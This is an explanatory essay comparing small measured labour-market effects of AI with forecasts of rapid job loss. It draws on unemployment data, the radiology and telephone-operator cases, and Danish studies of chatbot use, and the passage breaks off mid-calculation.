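# Small measured effects of AI, forecasts of rapid change, and how to act when they conflict

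## What the two camps claim and what their evidence measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and computer code came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Economists have since looked for effects on jobs, pay and wellbeing, and most of the effects they have found are small or disputed. Meanwhile, some AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies have forecast drastic changes to working life within a few years. Governments have to decide on unemployment insurance, retraining and the control of dangerous systems while informed people still disagree about which view is right.

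In the best-known forecast of job loss, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, US unemployment has stayed above 10% for an extended period only once on record, during the Great Depression. Three months after Amodei's forecast, the investment bank Goldman Sachs put the likely rise in unemployment from AI at about half a percentage point.

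The latest official unemployment rate is 4.0%, for November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). In a labour force of about 170.5 million, Goldman Sachs's half a percentage point equals about 850,000 people. Amodei's range equals 17 to 34 million unemployed, compared with about 6.9 million in November.

The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks (people awaiting recall from a layoff are an exception). Some people may have given up looking in November, when the labour force shrank by 178,000 and the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for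 one, fell from 61.9% to 61.8%. But IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) also reports that the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000. That fall is hard to reconcile with a large hidden population of workers whom AI has pushed out.

### Where the half point comes from

Goldman Sachs's *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), by Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, estimates AI's effect on unemployment using a rule of thumb from earlier technologies. It reports that each percentage point of productivity growth from labour-saving technology has typically raised the US jobless rate by 0.3 points, and that the effect has vanished after two years as people found other work. It forecasts that AI will raise productivity by about 15% once firms have fully adopted it. Spread over ten years, that is roughly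 1.5 points of extra growth a year, which would raise the jobless rate by a little under half a point (0.3 × 1.5). Over the whole transition, AI would displace 6 to 7% of workers, or 3 to 14% under other assumptions.

The ten-year timeline matters a great deal. California Insider quotes Briggs as saying that the same displacement within one to three years would add 2 to 2.5 points to unemployment. Starting from 4%, that would bring the rate to a little over 6%, a serious shock but still well short of 10%. At the same ratio, reaching 10% would require AI to displace roughly a sixth to a fifth of all workers within three years. So Amodei and Goldman Sachs disagree partly about how fast AI will take over work and partly about how much it will take over.

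Briggs has since raised his figure, estimating in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, about 15 million people. According to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs prevé que la IA desplace a uno de cada once* (2026), much of the increase comes from counting all jobs destroyed over time, including those of people who quickly find another, rather than only the people out of work at a given moment. The effect measured so far is much smaller. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) put it at 16,000 fewer new jobs a month over the past year and a 0.1-point rise in the unemployment rate.

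### Who belongs to which camp

The slow camp expects AI to change the economy over decades and usually cites present data and the history of earlier technologies. The fast camp expects AI to transform the economy within roughly a decade and usually cites trends in what AI systems can do. Goldman Sachs's economists fall between the two camps, since they expect wide adoption in about ten years but a mild effect on employment.

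It is tempting to read the camps as pessimists and optimists. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, separate the question of whether AI will transform society from the question of whether the transformation would be good, and point out that the first comes before the second. The names on each side bear them out. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts views of work into three loose groups:

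- The "alarmed", such as Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade.
- The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect gradual change over several decades or longer.
- The "excited", such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work for people than it removes.

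Andreessen writes that AI may bring the most dramatic economic boom of all time, with record growth in jobs and wages. He and Amodei both expect enormous change, but they disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. The patient group also disagrees about how useful AI is. It includes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who hold that AI will not even make people's jobs easier, and Narayanan, who calls it very useful for every knowledge worker. The economist David Autor, whom Tawil places among the excited, regards a revival of middle-class work as a possibility that depends on how society uses AI, rather than as a forecast.

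Tawil puts the progress of AI systems and their adoption by firms on a single axis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes what AI can do, where organisations deploy it, and how far society changes as a result. Language models did most of the drafting of this review for the research organisation RAND, and researchers directed and fact-checked it. It cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changes of wording can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, far too little to explain the 69-year gap. Many AI researchers evidently expect full automation to come long after machines are capable of doing all the work.

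A person can therefore expect AI to improve quickly and the economy to change slowly, and this is a common position. In a recent survey that Tawil cites, academic economists expected much better AI by 2030 but no dramatic difference in economic outcomes.

### Capability, diffusion and exposure

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Researchers might ask judges to compare the system's work with a professional's, or measure its time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

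Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms and people. In the summer of 2025, Goldman Sachs cited a survey in which 9.3% of US companies had used generative AI in production during the previous two weeks. By October 2026, according to Infobae, 23% of US establishments had built AI into their regular work. The two figures come from different questions, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but both indicate that most employers had not adopted AI. The slow camp's favourite precedent is electricity. Tawil recounts that factory owners had to redesign their floors to get the most out of it, which took more than forty years.

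AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. In one well-known estimate, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, together with software that developers were likely to build around it, could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46% of workers. This doesn't mean that 46% of jobs are at risk, because an exposure score alone doesn't show whether employment will rise or fall. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant, and employment falls while sales stay the same. But Finnish firms that bought automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products.

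If AI is already replacing people, workers in occupations highly exposed to it should be doing worse than other workers. Briggs and Dong looked for this in 2025 and found no significant correlation between exposure and job growth, unemployment, layoffs, hours or hourly earnings. They did find weak hiring in a few industries and among young technology workers.

Much of the argument between the camps goes wrong because their best evidence measures different things. The fast camp's best evidence is about what AI can do, while the slow camp's is about how AI spreads and what effects it has. Someone who expects adoption to take thirty years can accept that AI gets high test scores, and flat employment data is consistent with a forecast of sharp change in 2029.

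### How far a finding should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should count. For two rival views it takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one view seems relative to the other before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

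Suppose you wonder whether a neighbour has gone on holiday, and think she is four times as likely to be at home. The prior odds that she is away are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. At noon you notice that her curtains are closed. If the chance of that is 90% when she is away and 30% when she is at home, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the probability that she is away rises to 43%. At three in the morning you notice that her flat is silent. You may be certain of this, but her flat would be silent at that hour whether or not she was away, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1 and your belief should stay where it was.

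Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1. A careful study can easily produce a correct finding that is not diagnostic.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Amodei's forecast means unemployment will reach 10% at some point between May 2026 and May 2030, with every month equally likely. Six of those 48 months had passed by November 2026, so if the forecast is right, the probability that unemployment would not have reached 10% yet was 42/48, or 0.875. If Goldman Sachs's forecast is right, that probability was nearly 1. Someone who started at even odds between the two forecasts should therefore respond to the 4.0% unemployment rate by lowering their probability for Amodei's from 50% to about 47%. If unemployment still hasn't reached 10%, that probability should be 33% in May 2028 and zero in May 2030.

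This model is crude and probably favors the forecast too much. Outside a shock like the pandemic, unemployment takes many months to climb from 4 to 10%, so the absence of any climb should count against the forecast more than the calculation allows. Garicano relies on this point in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*. With the rate at 4.1%, only half a point above its level when ChatGPT came out, he sees no sign of a coming job apocalypse. Amodei's forecast is also hard to prove wrong on any date, because he said "could" and gave no probability.

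The state of the economy also weakens the evidence. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Briggs's finding that firms have historically automated routine work in recessions. The share of Americans in jobs such as clerk or machine operator held steady in expansions, then dropped in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 without recovering. If AI follows that pattern, low unemployment during an expansion is close to what both camps should expect. Explanations like this call for caution because they can excuse almost any failed prediction, but two other Goldman Sachs economists made this argument in October 2025, before the 2026 figures existed. In its outlook for 2027, the bank predicts that the calm will last about one more year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

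Much of the disagreement is about the prior odds, which Bayes' rule does not supply. Briggs and Dong start from history, noting that about 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940 and that past predictions that technology would make labour redundant have a poor record. Korinek replies in Transformer that earlier machines left people other work to move to, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could learn the new jobs too. Anyone who accepts that reply will give the historical record much less weight. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

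### What the forecasters have said since

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has conceded the most. At a bank's conference in Sydney in May 2026, he said that his company had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (Thubron, *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, though he said the danger might still prove real. In the vocabulary above, he claimed to have been right about capability and wrong about diffusion and its effects. He gave a thin reason for his change of mind, which was that he had let AI answer his messages and found that he and others cared about dealing with a person. Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, adds that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave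 him a motive to sound reassuring. By October he was again saying that AI will upend jobs, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*.

Amodei's views have changed less consistently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces them through four statements. In January 2026, eight months after the original forecast, Amodei described AI as a general substitute for human labour. In May he sounded milder, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and they become ten times as productive. In June he wrote that large and lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, and he called for wage insurance and a basic income.

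The May and June statements are compatible if they describe different stages. While AI does 90% of a job and the last tenth needs a person, employment holds up if customers want ten times the output. Customers may want that much more of some services, but Tawil doubts that companies would sue each other twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. Once AI does the last tenth too, the argument for continued employment no longer holds. Amodei has therefore qualified his account of the transition but has not withdrawn his forecast of its outcome.

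The most direct challenge to him came from his own company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a synthesis of 18 months of its research and wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market so far. Unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, relative to workers whose jobs contain few. Because McCrory grouped jobs by how people actually use Claude, his comparison comes closer to measuring diffusion than one based on what AI could do in principle. He attributes the result to AI's uneven abilities. He found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors.

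Lichtenberg presents this as a refutation of Amodei. It is strong evidence against the claim that AI is already a wholesale substitute for office workers, since that should have opened a gap between the two groups. It is much weaker evidence about 2029. McCrory limited his forecast to one year and does not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027, while the period Amodei named runs until May 2030.

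## Radiology: a 2016 forecast of job loss that can now be checked

Few forecasts about AI and jobs are old enough to check. The best known of these dates from 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get much more experience. He allowed that it might take ten years, but both deadlines have now passed.

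The economist Joshua Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates the prediction in this statement from the prescription. Hinton predicted that AI would take over reading images, a claim about capability that fell within his expertise. His prescription, to stop training radiologists, assumed that hospitals would soon need fewer of them. That depends on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and what the law allows, and Hinton had no special knowledge of these. Gans recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself.

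### How well the software reads

The capability claim came true for one disease within about a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models for hundreds of diseases, and these models beat human readers on benchmarks, which are standardised tests on images with known answers. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI. Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) puts radiology's share at about three quarters, or roughly 1,050. The American College of Radiology keeps a shorter list of just over 500 imaging products.

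These counts are a poor guide to accuracy. The maker of a tool that assists a doctor only has to show that the tool performs as well as those already on sale. Most models detect a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover an ordinary day. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans. According to Mousa, accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from a hospital that did not supply the training data.

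The longest record of use in real clinics comes from much older software. In the 1990s, trials suggested that computer prompts helped radiologists find breast cancer, and by 2010 about 74% of US mammograms went through such a program. According to Mousa, an analysis of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while colleagues who read the same films without them caught 68%. Many of those who saw the prompts seem to have taken the absence of one to mean that the film showed no cancer. Those programs were primitive, so the results are weak evidence about how well today's models read scans, but they are better evidence that a tool's good test results can disappear once doctors start relying on it.

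Opinions about the current software vary. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes a claim by Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, that AI could replace a great many radiologists right now. *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, an article by the software vendor Rad AI, quotes a narrower claim from another hospital chief, David Lubarsky, that AI reads scans correctly 99.97% of the time when the patient is low-risk and the scan is essentially negative. That figure covers only scans with nothing wrong, so a program that called every scan normal would score 100%. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón rates AI about level with an ordinary radiologist on emergency chest and bone X-rays, but below a specialist. He also finds that it creates more work than it saves, for instance by flagging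 nipples as possible tumours.

Hinton therefore deserves partial credit on capability. Software beat radiologists on benchmarks for common findings well within his five years, but after ten years nobody has shown that it does better across the full range of images in ordinary hospitals. He told the New York Times, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports, that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate. His assessment of his forecast is fair on capability but generous on jobs, because demand for radiologists went up.

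### What happened to the jobs

US hospitals offered 1,478 training posts in radiology in 2026, about 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Fewer people applied. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) estimates that 81% of applicants got a place in 2025, up from 67% in 2023, an unusually competitive year. Fear of AI may have put some students off, but these figures alone can't show that it did.

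Mousa reports that the number of radiologists has kept rising and that vacancy rates are at record highs. She puts average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives $571,000 for the same year. US consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real increase was closer to 10% on Mousa's figure. Some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, counts 600 missing workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. This shortage is often mentioned alongside Hinton's forecast but isn't evidence about it, because the missing workers are technologists, who operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images.

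The claim about jobs failed on every one of these measures, but the measures don't isolate the effect of AI. An ageing population needed more scans over the same decade, and nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without the software.

### A task inside a job

A job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, where a task is a single piece of work, such as deciding whether a scan shows a bleed. A radiologist might begin the day with a queue of scans that software has sorted by urgency. She interprets one using the patient's history, phones the surgeon about it, corrects a trainee's draft, changes the settings for a scan that another doctor has ordered, and signs her reports. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

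Suppose software took over all of that reading and nobody had to check it. The remaining work would fill 64% of the day, so each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients. Hospitals would need 36% fewer radiologists if doctors ordered the same number of scans as before, but just as many radiologists if doctors ordered 56% more scans.

Demand has grown that much before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT within a year. The median wait for an X-ray report on patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors then ordered more scans per visit, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because scanners also got faster. According to Mousa, no radiologists lost their jobs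 because of the switch to digital images.

The calculation depends heavily on the 36% figure. A reader of Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work from home and look at images nearly all day. If a radiologist spends 90% of her time reading images, fully automating that work would multiply her capacity by ten, and scanning could not plausibly grow that much.

Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026) that hospitals could still keep radiologists if separating scan reading from the rest of the work costs too much. In the accompanying working paper (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026), they model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can either help with or do alone. When the tasks cost little to separate, which they call a weak bundle, AI takes over one task, the job narrows, and employment can fall if cheaper output does not attract enough extra demand.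 When separating them costs too much, AI makes the worker better at the whole job and the worker stays.

*The task is not the job*, an essay by Garicano in Silicon Continent, lists what makes a job a strong bundle, meaning one whose tasks are hard to split between a person and a machine. Customers' needs may be hard to predict, so splitting the work would require constant handovers. Doing one task may improve another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. And when a machine drafts and a person signs, it can be hard to establish who caused an error, so clients and regulators want someone they can hold responsible.

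In radiology, the question of responsibility has had the most visible effect. The FDA lets software read scans without a doctor only if the maker proves, among other things, that it will reject images it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, is one of the few products to meet this standard. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. But governments and insurers can change these rules. The maker of IDx-DR already promises to compensate clinics for the program's mistakes if the clinics use it as directed.

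### Telephone operators, an occupation that did shrink

Writers chose the radiology case after its outcome was known, often to reassure people about AI. Gans calls radiologists the canary in the coal mine, arguing that their survival is good news for everyone else because their work looked so easy to automate. That follows only if radiologists were more vulnerable than other workers. In one respect they were less vulnerable, because their work requires a licensed person's signature and few office jobs do. A fair test also needs to include an occupation that did lose jobs.

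In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened when AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced them with dial telephones and mechanical switches. Cities changed over at different times, so they could compare each city before and after the change, and with cities that still had operators. They used census records for more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed over by 1940. After a city's changeover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%.

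Their national figures look quite different:

| Census year | Operators in the telephone industry | Of these, white American-born women aged 16–25 | Operators in other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 6,000 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 23,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 41,000 |

By 1930 AT&T had moved 32% of its telephones to dial, yet the industry employed 35% more operators than in 1920 because the network was growing so fast. A 1920 forecast that the occupation would disappear would have looked wrong after ten years, and Hinton's forecast is now ten years old. Between 1930 and 1940 the number of young operators fell by about 60%, though the Depression may account for part of that.

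Feigenbaum and Gross also traced individual operators to the next census and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators over 25 whose city had changed over were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later. Across all ages, those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them, and found work as typists, secretaries and waitresses. New jobs offset less of the loss in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. Overall employment can therefore stay steady even when people already in an occupation lose their jobs or move to lower-paying ones.

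The operators are also a problem for the bundle argument, at least as a long-term reassurance, because bundling delayed the automation of their work for decades but did not prevent it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, a companion study by Feigenbaum and Gross, examines why AT&T took most of a century to automate such a narrow task. They found that call switching was tied to nearly everything else the company did, and that automation began only once the company had adapted its organisation and the technology to each other.

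### AI that could do the whole bundle

People who expect rapid change can reply that radiology is a test of the wrong kind of AI. A model that looks for one finding in one type of image can't phone a surgeon or weigh a patient's history, so people kept those tasks. Amodei and others are forecasting the effects of general systems that might do all of them. An economist on the other side of the debate, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, nearly concedes this point. He expects most jobs to be reasonably safe as long as AI doesn't leap to something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

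Radiologists would have been about as busy in 2026 whether or not AI systems that can do all of their tasks arrive in 2030, so their continued employment doesn't help us predict whether such systems will arrive. It is strong evidence against inferring the loss of a job from a high score on one task. Anyone who forecasts job losses from benchmark results has to explain why the score would lead to those losses, which Hinton did not do.

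Even if an AI system could do everything a radiologist does, someone would still have to answer for its mistakes. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle be held responsible itself, but points out that the licensing, company registries and courts used for people took centuries to develop. The compensation promise behind IDx-DR suggests that, at least for narrow uses, it would be quicker for the manufacturer to take on the liability.

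### What a medical student should have done in 2016

An American who started medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025, just before Hinton's longer deadline, so she had good reason to take his forecast seriously. Because students choose a specialty near the end of medical school, she could have spent three years watching whether hospitals were cutting radiology posts before she had to decide.

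A final-year student had to decide at once, but much of the useful evidence already existed. The study of how radiologists spend their time was four years old, the disappointing results from mammography had been published, and a doctor had to sign the reports. She could have believed everything Hinton said about images and still expected to find work. The sensible choice was to go into radiology if she liked it, and to lean towards the parts that involve patients, procedures and advice to other doctors. She should also have learned to read scans well, even if she expected software to do most of it, because a doctor can't safely hand over a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) makes the same point to today's trainees.

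Following Hinton's advice would have been a much bigger mistake for the people who ran the training programmes than for a student, who could switch to another specialty and still have a career in medicine. If a country had stopped training radiologists in 2016, it would have had almost no new ones from about 2021, and it would have needed about five years after restarting training to produce any more.

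## Danish employment records: no measurable effect on pay or hours

Radiology is a single occupation, and the software that was supposed to replace radiologists did one narrow task. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can help with part of the work in many office jobs, so their effects should be easier to find. The most thorough search for these effects was in Denmark, where the tax authorities record every employee's pay and hours each month and the national statistics office can contact every resident through a digital mailbox. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots at work, then looked up how their earnings had changed.

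The researchers worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 usable responses each time. The second set came from 7,000 workplaces. Fewer than a quarter of those invited replied, so chatbot enthusiasts might have answered more often than others. To check for this, the researchers randomly varied the reward for taking part, and found no sign that including more reluctant people would have changed the results.

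The study covers 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time on at least one task: software development, IT support, customer support, marketing, journalism, law, teaching, accounting, financial advice, human resources and clerical work. Effects on pay or hours ought to appear in these jobs first. Danish employers can also hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones, so employment law is unlikely to be hiding an effect.

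By late 2024, 43% of these workers had an employer that encouraged chatbot use, and 6% had one that banned it. Many workers used chatbots, but most used them lightly. Where employers had taken no initiative, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily.

### Comparing changes in pay

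Chatbot users earned more than other people in the same occupation, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbot use and about 4% if not. They already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can't be the reason.

Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of chatbots from existing differences between users and non-users. Suppose that in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the accountants who would later use chatbots earned 44,000 kroner a month and the others earned 40,000. Two years later, the first group earned 46,200 and the second 42,000. Pay rose by 5% in both groups, so the difference between the two changes is zero, and the users' 10% lead was there from the start. If the users' pay had risen by 7% instead, to 47,080 kroner, the researcher would attribute the extra two percentage points to chatbots.

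The method assumes that without chatbots both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups' pay grew at the same rate beforehand. Humlum and Vestergaard checked data back to January 2021 and found that future users' earnings were already growing slightly faster, so their main estimates also subtract that earlier trend. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's size, age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in which employers encouraged chatbots. Similar people in similar firms therefore worked under quite different policies. The results were the same when the researchers used only the differences in chatbot use that came from those policies.

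### What the estimates rule out

The estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero. This is a null result, meaning that the researchers could not distinguish any effect from zero. Its value depends on how large an effect they could have missed, since a survey of forty people, for example, would miss almost any effect chatbots had.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) originally ruled out average effects on pay or hours above 1%. The March 2026 version uses the same two surveys but rules out only average effects above 2%, two years after the launch of ChatGPT. An intermediate draft already had the 2% bound but still claimed to challenge "narratives of imminent disruption". The 2026 abstract drops that claim and concludes that new technology reshapes work well before it shows up in earnings or hours.

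The looser bound matters because the gains were small. In the 2025 version, the average time saving was 3%. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, the 2026 estimates would have detected it, but if they had passed on only a third, the estimates could not distinguish the resulting 1% rise from no rise. Subtracting the earlier trend can also remove part of an effect that builds up slowly. The month-by-month estimates don't subtract it, but they rule out only effects above 3%.

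The researchers also found no change in earnings in the groups where an effect should have been largest, which were people who used chatbots every day, people who had started by late 2023, and people who said they saved more than an hour a day. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations either, though those estimates have much wider margins of error. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, total hours changed by less than 2% relative to other workplaces, and hiring and departures stayed steady. Employment of young workers fell in several of the occupations, but no faster at these workplaces than elsewhere. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

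Several things could explain why people who saved an hour a day did not earn more. Teachers' pay is negotiated centrally, but software developers and marketing staff negotiate individually, and their pay showed no effect either. Employers may not have noticed the time saved, so they didn't reward it. Some workers may be happy with easier work instead of higher pay, and others may overestimate the time they save.

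### New tasks and new occupations

About 85% of users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, some of them new. About 17% of users had taken on work that didn't exist before chatbots where employers were active, compared with 8% where employers had taken no initiative. The new work included writing with AI and checking its output. Lawyers drew up rules for using AI, and many teachers had to detect homework that students had written with it. One in ten teachers who had never used chatbots at work also reported extra work because of them.

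The only change in the official records was in people's occupations. Between November 2022 and December 2024, chatbot users moved more work into new occupations than non-users did, by about four full-time jobs per hundred people. Many of the users who switched went into IT support or office work, where newcomers need no licence and can choose their own tools. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers.

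This is weak evidence of a large benefit from AI, because the comparison is with everyone who had a job at both dates, most of whom stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupation for better pay, with or without a chatbot, so a better test would compare switchers who use chatbots with switchers who don't. Changing occupation could also lead people to use chatbots, since someone new to a job has more reason to ask for help. The 4% comes from the month-by-month method. The method behind the 2% bound on earnings gives a shift of only about 1.3% of a full-time job.

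### What the comparison could miss

The records end in December 2024, five months before Amodei forecast mass unemployment. Humlum and Vestergaard studied chatbots, and their economic model assumes that AI produces nothing unless a worker prompts it. The fast camp's forecasts mostly concern agents, AI systems that carry out a long series of steps on their own. A null result for chatbots is therefore weak evidence about the effect of agents. In their summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the researchers describe generative AI as being in its "early innings".

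The individual comparison also leaves out some of the people whom AI might have hurt. The second survey round covered only people working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it would have missed a clerk who had lost her job and left the field by then. The workplace comparison fills part of this gap because it follows everyone who worked at a workplace before ChatGPT, including those who later left.

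It is harder to measure how chatbots affect people who don't use them. Suppose chatbots made accounting cheaper and lowered every accountant's pay by 5%. Users and non-users would lose equally, so a difference-in-differences estimate would be zero. Economists call this undetected shared effect the missing intercept. Humlum and Vestergaard offer several reasons to think it is small. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which makes a large shared fall unlikely. Their model also implies that users can affect non-users' pay only if the users' own pay or employment changes, and neither did. Finally, 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

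The steady share is the most convincing of these, because it doesn't depend on a model or on people knowing what they would otherwise have earned. None of them would detect a small common effect, such as a few firms halting hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

### Newer records from the central bank

Later Danish data also show no wage response, but they do show lower employment than expected at firms that adopted AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, used an official survey to find firms that first reported using AI in 2023, then compared each firm's later employment with its 2021–2022 trend. Relative to firms that reported no AI use, the adopters' employment was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The adopters hired fewer people rather than laying people off, and all of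 the shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers.

The extra year of data can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Bonin and colleagues found that the gap widened fairly steadily from 2023, so it must have been several per cent by the end of 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out anything above 2%. Employer size may explain part of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed all the relevant workers at most of the workplaces they sampled, so large employers probably count for more in their results. The bank's researchers found no shortfall at large firms.

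The bank's researchers do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Their trend is based on only two years, and if the future adopters grew unusually fast in those years, a return to normal growth would look like a decline. But employment at adopters fell 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and only 7% below trend in others. A general slowdown wouldn't produce that pattern unless hiring in the exposed occupations had been unusually strong beforehand.

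Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) quotes Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, as saying that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark". She also said that people who would have joined these firms seem to have found work elsewhere, since total employment shows no clear effect. Myllerup (2026) reports in *Nationalbanken* that Krogstrup would not call the result a sign that AI is taking jobs.

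### How far the null should move a belief

Suppose someone gives the fast view a 20% chance and the slow view 80%. The figures that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and readers can substitute their own.

Someone who holds the fast view has little reason to expect chatbots to have changed pay by December 2024, so say that the view gives the Danish null a probability of 0.9. The slow view makes it slightly more likely, say 0.98. One economist in the slow camp, Daron Acemoglu, expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in productivity, and an effect that small would hardly show in anyone's pay after two years. The probability of the fast view after the null is then:

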